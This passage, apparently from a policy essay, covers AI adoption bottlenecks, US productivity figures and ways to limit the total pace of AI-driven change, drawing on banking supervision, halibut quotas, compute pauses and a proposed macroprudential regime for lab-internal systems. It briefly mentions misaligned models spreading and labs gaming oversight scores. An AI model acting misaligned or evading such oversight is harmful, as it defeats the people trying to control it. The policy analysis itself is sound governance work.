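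A firm can have a working tool and still fail to use it. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026) reports that some companies shelved successful automations, or went back to doing the work by hand, because staff objected, the new division of work was uneven or supporting measures were missing. An AI licence can speed up an employee's own work, but somebody else usually decides procedures such as who signs off an invoice. The head of operations at a hotel services company told the interviewers that an individual has no authority to change how work is done.

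These interviews cannot show that reorganising caused the gains, because managers may reorganise around the uses that already look most valuable, which would produce the same pattern. Everyone interviewed was a customer of the company that ran the interviews. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose companies for variety and do not present them as representative.

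Surveys by other companies that sell AI or advice about it have similar weaknesses. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* attributes twice as much of AI's reported impact to organisational factors, such as culture and managers' support, as to individual effort. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* cites a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that only 34 per cent of enterprises use AI to deeply transform their core processes and products. But 80 per cent of the more than 500 technical leaders surveyed for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* said their investments in agents had already brought measurable returns. If all these figures are roughly right, many firms get some return without deep reorganisation.

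### American productivity

Official statistics show no clear acceleration in US productivity growth since AI use became common. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the latest figure, an annualised rise of 3.6 per cent in output per hour outside farming, or about 0.9 per cent in the quarter itself. The annualised rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 per cent. Quarterly rates vary widely. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, alongside heavy business investment in AI, but productivity had grown by only 1.9 per cent over the whole year to that quarter.

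Longer periods are more informative. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from CME Group, the 2025 figure from Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, and the latest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity grew fastest in 2024, before AI agents spread. CME Group says federal layoffs and a long government shutdown held growth back in 2025, so the underlying trend may have been a little better.

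The statistics do not separate AI's contribution from other causes, and economists disagree widely about its size. Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined, by about 0.7 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI in that time by the average saving on each. He took those savings from experiments with early chatbots, so stronger tools could make his figure too low. By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He assumes that employers can reorganise that quickly.

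Workers' estimates fall between these forecasts. They suggest that the share of work hours saved by AI has risen by about 0.3 points a year since late 2024. If workers had turned all of that time into output, AI would have accounted for about a seventh of the 2.1 per cent growth in output per hour. With wages at about 60 per cent of output, the same saving would add about 0.17 points a year to total factor productivity, two and a half times Acemoglu's ceiling. But these estimates leave out losses, such as the hours colleagues spend checking what AI users send them.

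On the J-curve view, the official figures are too low because they leave out the time firms are now investing in new processes. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, gives some reason to doubt that this investment is large yet. Executives told her that businesses were spending billions on AI tools but most had not worked out what to do next. Buying licences does not count as the investment in new processes that produces a J-curve.

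### An adaptive limit

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a contributor to the debate over slowing AI argued that AI development should slow because organisations adapt slowly. On this argument, an economy can adjust to new technology only up to a maximum rate, called its adaptive limit. Prices, contracts, training and elections take years to respond, so the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a tool like the first version of ChatGPT, and anything faster brings shocks without extra benefit. The contributor therefore proposed that governments limit growth in the computation used to train the largest models to 58 per cent a year, a doubling every 18 months. On that schedule, GPT-4 would have appeared in 2029.

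The five-to-ten-year estimate is an intuition based on how long people stay in jobs and how often they vote, not a measurement. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that faster progress brings no benefit. Firms do not have to absorb each model before they start on the next. A company that adopts AI in 2026 can skip every earlier version, and if a new model works through the same software as the old one, staff can use it the same day. Readers made this point at the time, and one compared it to poorer countries that adopted mobile phones without building landlines. A single limit for the whole economy also hides large differences between, say, a hospital and a two-person design studio.

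The argument must also explain how AI could shock an economy that cannot absorb it any faster. The best explanation is that AI's benefits and harms reach the economy in different ways. An insurer has to reorganise before AI can speed up its claims processing, but a fraudster can use a voice-cloning tool without the insurer's cooperation. If so, faster AI development would bring more harm at once and most of the benefit only later. This is a better reason for slowing down than the claim that society gains nothing from faster progress, and it does not assume that the whole economy has a single limit on how fast it can adapt.

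### Why the limit might give way

AI can do part of the work of reorganising a firm, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. It can write the software that connects two departments, document a process or draft training material. Of about 100 AI-built programs that Anthropic's interviewers could classify, 80 per cent automated work that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. One company rebuilt an old application that would have cost $250,000 to replace. In the survey of technical leaders, 46 per cent named integration with existing systems as an obstacle, and coding agents can help with much of that.

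Reorganisation has its own weak links, though. Suppose a project takes two years, half of it spent on software and half on agreeing who does what, persuading staff and retraining them. If AI made the software work instant, the project would still take a year. Interviewees named staff resistance almost as often as the burden of checking. AI does little to reduce that resistance and may make it worse. Faisal reports that automation imposed from above made people worry about surveillance and losing their jobs, and that some of the experts needed to make a process work resisted it.

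New firms avoid much of this because they have no old process to replace. A manufacturer building a new plant in 1920 could put a motor on each machine from the start. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's possible scenario in which single founders direct swarms of agents and earn billions. That is speculation by a company that sells the agents, but less extreme new firms could also change an industry. If firms built around AI had 1 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in under six years, even if no established firm reorganised.

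However, new firms still need customers, and evidence from app stores suggests that many would fail to find them. Developers published more programs, but people did not use new programs more. A start-up avoids having to reorganise itself, but its customers still have to reorganise to use what it sells. A hospital, for example, has to fit the product into its own routines.

Other changes do not involve firms. The shifts in writing and public knowledge sharing took a few years, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days, because each person could act without waiting for others to change how they worked.

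### Where reorganisation sets the pace

Organisational change limits AI's effect where an output matters only if other people change how they work to use it. This covers most of what official statistics count as production in established firms, such as building cars, settling insurance claims, running hospitals and processing benefits. The safety case is roughly right that change in these domains will be gradual, but the need to check AI output is only part of the reason. Firms must also overcome resistance, retrain staff and settle who has authority to change a process, so abolishing approvals would not remove all the delays.

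Slow organisational change does not limit AI's effects where the recipient of its output can act alone. A reader can believe a false claim, an applicant can send a polished letter, an inventor can file a patent application and a depositor can move money without waiting for an organisation to change. The limit is also weak for software that one person writes for their own use, and for many kinds of fraud. Much of the harm feared from rapid AI-driven change falls in these cases, where neither slow organisations nor a cap on each operator's approval pace offers much protection.

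AI laboratories fall between the two. They are few and well funded, and they have already rebuilt their work around agents. Wilmers and colleagues describe Anthropic as having thoroughly moulded its workflows around AI, so the delays that hold back a hospital affect it less. Its remaining bottlenecks are people's attention, experiments and chips, and it has a strong motive to ease all three.

Even where slow organisational change limits economic impact, it delays change without capping how fast change can eventually become. Reorganisation that takes many firms years to prepare can pay off in all of them at about the same time. American manufacturers waited about 40 years for the main gains from electricity, then got a large part of them in the 1920s.

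## Limits set on the total instead of on each person

Slow organisations and caps on each operator's approvals do not limit the total rate of AI-driven change, so capping the total requires a direct limit on it. Bank supervisors and fisheries managers faced this problem long before AI.

### Safe banks in an unsafe system

Microprudential rules keep each bank sound, while macroprudential rules limit distress across the whole financial system. Borio (2003) explained the difference in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, written for the Bank for International Settlements. A microprudential supervisor looks at the risk in each bank and accepts whatever total results. A macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss the system can bear, then limits each bank according to how much it adds to that loss.

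Suppose ten banks each have a 1 per cent chance of failing this year. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is practically zero. If they all hold the same mortgages and fail together, that chance is 1 per cent. A supervisor who assesses each bank separately would find the same 1 per cent risk in both cases.

Banks can also create risk by protecting themselves. A bank that expects trouble has good reason to lend less and sell assets, but if every bank does so, asset prices fall and they may all end up worse off. In a later paper, Borio attributes financial crises partly to fallacies of composition, in which people assume that what is true of each part is true of the whole. The safety case for human approval commits this fallacy when it infers that society will change slowly because each operator approves changes slowly.

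Limits on the total can be less strict for individuals. Borio argues that bank-by-bank supervision tends to become too strict, because any bank failure, even one that matters little to the economy, can damage a supervisor's reputation. After the crisis of 2007–08, regulators added macroprudential rules to the international banking standards known as Basel III. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes two of them: stricter requirements for banks whose failure would threaten the others, and a capital buffer that regulators raise when credit grows unusually fast.

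In practice, a limit on the total still becomes a limit on each bank or person, but the regulator recalculates it as the system grows. In the invented country with a million operators, a cap of 20 approvals a day let the total triple in a year. To hold the total at its original 8 million hours of labour a day, the regulator would have had to lower the cap to fewer than seven approvals. AI companies do something similar when they lower each customer's quota at busy times.

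### The race for halibut

A limit on each fishing boat leaves people free to buy more boats, or boats that catch more. In Alaska's Bristol Bay, for example, salmon boats may be no longer than 32 feet, so owners built them wider and more powerful. In the product formula, *N* is the number of boats and *s* is each boat's catching power.

A limit on the total catch protects the fish but can cause a race if nobody owns a share of the catch. Before 1995, managers of the halibut fishery off Alaska set a total for each year and closed the season once the fleet had caught it. New boats could join, and crews could get more fish only by catching them before others did. A total of 10,000 tonnes would last 100 days if 100 boats each caught a tonne a day, but two days if 1,000 boats each caught five tonnes a day. On the main halibut grounds, the season shrank from months in the 1970s to two or three openings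 of about a day each by the early 1990s. Crews fished in dangerous weather, and processors had to freeze most of the catch because it arrived all at once.

In 1995, the US government gave boat owners percentage shares of the annual catch limit, which they could fish at any time in a season of about eight months or sell to someone else. The race to fish ended and the number of boats fell sharply, while the annual limit stayed in place. But owners received their shares free, in proportion to their past catches, and most crew members and newcomers had to buy theirs.

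A total limit on AI use could cause the same kind of race. If arXiv accepted only the first 20,000 papers each month, authors would rush to submit on the first day. The regulator could prevent the race by dividing the limit into shares, but would then have to decide who gets them.

### Five totals that someone could limit

| Total | What to count | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who use a model in a month | Companies that offer the model |
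| Computing capacity | AI chips in data centres | Chip makers and data-centre owners |
| Intake | Hours that reviewers spend on submissions | Patent offices, courts, journals |
| New models | Training runs and releases | AI laboratories |
| Reliance on one model | Share of agents that run on each model | Firms that use agents, and their supervisors |

### Users

European law already attaches duties to the number of users, though it does not limit that number. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk, and the criteria it must consider include the number of registered end-users and the model's reach. It must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users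 in the EU.

Experts disagree about whether these criteria could cover an ordinary model that many people use. Hacker and colleagues think the criteria remain tied to the Act's focus on the most advanced models. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a report for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues think a test based on reach is legally feasible. They mainly worry about models' biases, which may barely affect one conversation but could shift public opinion over millions. They expect this harm to be less severe than that from dangerous capabilities, but think it is almost certainly happening already.

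On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Act's strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

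OpenAI counted 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that this is only part of ChatGPT's user base, since many conversations don't involve a web search. It is unclear whether the DSA's duties cover those conversations, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

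If 45 million were a ceiling, ChatGPT would have to turn away 114 million of its European search users. The actual rule puts little burden on users because it places the obligations on the company and lets the service grow. A real ceiling would also have the opposite weakness to a per-operator pace cap, since it would fix the number of users, *N*, and let the other factors rise. For example, the remaining 45 million could each hand over a week of work at a time.

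Röttger and colleagues propose that providers report how many people send more than a set number of requests to each model every month. They reject surveys because most people do not know which version of a model they are using. Counting is harder when people use a model through another company's software. If a firm builds an app for a million customers on someone else's model, the model's provider may see only one user, so the firm would have to report its users too.

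A provider could probably get around a per-model ceiling by spreading its customers over several versions. The count would also miss people who only read what a model wrote. Röttger and colleagues exclude them because otherwise nearly every internet user would count as within reach of the major models.

### Computing capacity

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed an emergency limit on the world's computing capacity. In his essay *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. If liability rules for AI proved too weak, he would want a "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. Windows Central quotes him as aiming to cut available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity time to prepare.

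According to Bitcoinist, the pause would rely on specialised chips inside the most powerful AI machines. The chips would require weekly signatures from several international bodies, and the machines would stop without them. Nobody could authorise one machine without authorising the rest, so the signatories could not quietly exempt a favoured company.

Such a switch would not be usable soon unless owners could add the mechanism to existing machines. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year and only new machines have the mechanism. After two years, old machines would still supply a ninth of the total, so switching off all the new ones would cut capacity by 89 per cent. A 99 per cent cut would be possible only after a little over four years. Machines outside the scheme, including home computers, would keep running, and better software would let them do more each year.

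A 90 per cent cut would still leave room for a lot of AI use. In the earlier example of 27,000 racks of chips, the ceiling would fall from 467 trillion to about 47 trillion tokens a day, almost 19 times what people's ChatGPT messages would have needed in mid-2025. But the owners of the remaining chips would decide whether to use them for chatbots, coding agents or their own research, and might put ordinary users last. When the pause ended, capacity would immediately rise at least tenfold, and firms that had spent two years without AI would all get it back at the same time.

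Buterin does not favour a permanent ceiling. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports his reply in December 2025 to the US senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a moratorium on new data centres. Buterin wanted governments and engineers to build the emergency control instead of slowing AI development now.

### Intake

Naito proposes that institutions limit the total time their reviewers spend, in addition to limiting submissions per person. A patent office might allow 100 hours of review a week. To set that limit, it would compare past workloads with error rates and stay below the point where errors start to rise. It would also plant faults in some submissions to check that reviewers still catch them. Unfinished work would wait until the next week, so reviewers would not have to hurry when more submissions arrived.

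Suppose each application takes four hours to review, so the office can review 25 a week. If 25 arrive each week at first and the number doubles every year, 200 will arrive each week after three years, and the office can review only one in eight. Naito proves that if submissions keep growing by a constant percentage, the share that reviewers can check falls towards zero. The office must then ration access or let the queue grow without end.

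Naito suggests making people wait longer for submissions above their allowance. He prefers a wait to a fee because people's wealth differs far more than the hours in their day. An office could also hold a lottery while protecting everyone's filing date. He points out that hospitals treat every patient, though not all at once. Rationing happens even without a cap, because overloaded reviewers ration their attention without telling anyone.

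Under an intake limit, applicants could try to fit more into each submission, and some would go to court. In 2007, the US patent office issued a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge. An intake limit also needs an institution that decides what takes effect. Patent offices and courts do this, but no institution reviews the advice a chatbot gives someone about resigning.

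### New models

Laboratories can limit how quickly they supply new models. If a leading laboratory postpones training its next model by six weeks to improve its security, dangerous capabilities might be delayed by less than six weeks, because its researchers could keep improving their methods in the meantime.

The delay would not slow the use of models already on sale. In six weeks, ChatGPT would gain about 50 million weekly users at its recent pace, and OpenRouter's traffic would grow by about two-thirds if it kept rising as fast as it did in the first eight months of 2026. If the laboratory used the idle training chips to serve customers, the delay could even increase the use of its existing models.

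Slower releases can still postpone sudden jumps in use. Submissions to arXiv accelerated soon after companies released models that could work through long tasks, and the jump would probably have come later if the companies had released those models later. A short delay does users little harm. But outsiders can see a release much more easily than the start of a training run, so they mostly have to take a laboratory's word that it has paused training. Rivals do not have to pause, and customers who want a newer model can switch to them.

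### Reliance on one model

Nagaraj and Lee argue that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, because a fault in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it at once. They argue that firms left to themselves will spend too little on prevention, because part of the damage from one firm's failure spreads to others. The risk also grows as more agents use the same model, because the reward for attacking it rises while the cost of the attack may stay the same.

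A bank supervisor could ask each bank how many of its agents' transactions run on each model, and then allow no model more than a quarter of the industry's total. Even if one model was clearly the best, at least three-quarters of the transactions would have to run on others. When a model reached its limit, the supervisor would have to decide which banks had to switch. If the rule was first come, first served, banks would have a reason to adopt the most popular model early, as halibut crews raced for fish.

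A company could evade the limit by selling the same model under several names. Even if none did, models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so four models with a quarter of the total each could still fail on the same cases. Supervisors would have to test for this, which is harder than counting brands.

### A macroprudential proposal for AI

Mehta's July 2026 proposal applies the banking approach to the AI systems that laboratories use internally. These systems often include the most capable models, and most current rules apply only once a company releases a product. A government clearinghouse would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to groups ready to respond. Three measurements would determine how much testing, isolation and independent auditing each system needs.

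One of them, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model *m* could do:

ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) × *A*(*m*) × *R*(*m*)

*C* is the computation used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* its reach, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far. Another measurement is the number of hours of adversarial testing, with more weight given to testers who have fuller access. With Mehta's provisional weights, 100 hours count as 100 if the testers have full access and as 20 if they can only send prompts, before an adjustment for the testers' independence. The remaining measurement is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

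An index would track how fast the largest laboratories' combined capabilities were growing. When the index rose, the coordinator would have to tighten requirements or publicly justify not doing so. The index would measure a total that no laboratory can see alone, much as regulators compare the growth of credit with the size of the economy.

The proposal does not cover mass use, though Mehta suggests that it could later extend to public products. The formula would need to change first, because it measures a model's reach relative to the most widely used model. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the sector, but this also means that scores cannot reflect growth in total use. A model with a training score of 100, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 scores 40, and it would still score 40 if every model's user base doubled, because its reach would still be 0.5.

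Mehta also describes the limits of the banking analogy. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but they have no equivalent way to check a model's capability. Investors continually reprice a bank's risk, but not a laboratory's. Credit cycles last years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks. If a bank's buffers fail, the central bank can lend it money, but nobody has a similar remedy for a misaligned system that has already spread. Mehta accepts that the measurements might therefore give false assurance, and proposes testing them in simulated emergencies before anyone relies on them.

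Laboratories would also have a reason to manipulate the scores, as banks did with their own risk estimates. Banking rules now require a bank's total estimate to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard method, and Mehta suggests standard scoring tables for AI. The American agencies in the proposal have no legal power to require reports, so the scheme would have to be voluntary at first.

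### The case against a total cap

When demand exceeds a total cap, somebody has to decide who goes without. First-come rules cause races, auctions favour the rich, and shares based on past use favour established companies. Officials could choose directly, but that power is also dangerous. Mehta warns that large laboratories might shape the rules or be the only ones able to afford compliance, and that a government might use its position to spy on laboratories or punish those out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include court review of important decisions and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

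A cap also blocks useful work along with harmful work. If one approval in a hundred does harm and a cap blocks approvals at random, it blocks 99 harmless approvals for every harmful one. For ordinary misuse, rules against the harmful uses would block much less useful work. A total cap makes more sense when the harm comes from the total itself, as when reviewers receive more than they can check or one fault affects every agent. Its supporters therefore need to show that the pace of change does harm even when each change is good.

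They would also need a way to measure that pace. Chips are the easiest thing to count, but the same chips can help a fraudster or a hospital. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason not to wait for perfect measurements. In systems where small failures can cascade, early action on limited information may succeed where later, better-informed action would fail, as with lockdowns at the start of a pandemic. They add that rules must be able to change as evidence arrives, and must cover so many people and firms that manual oversight may fail.

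This is a good argument for preparing limits early, but a weaker one for imposing a ceiling now. A regulator who sets the wrong total can correct it only if someone measures the effects. Some of that evidence may come from OpenAI's data, which approved researchers will be able to request to study systemic risks under ChatGPT's new status in Europe.
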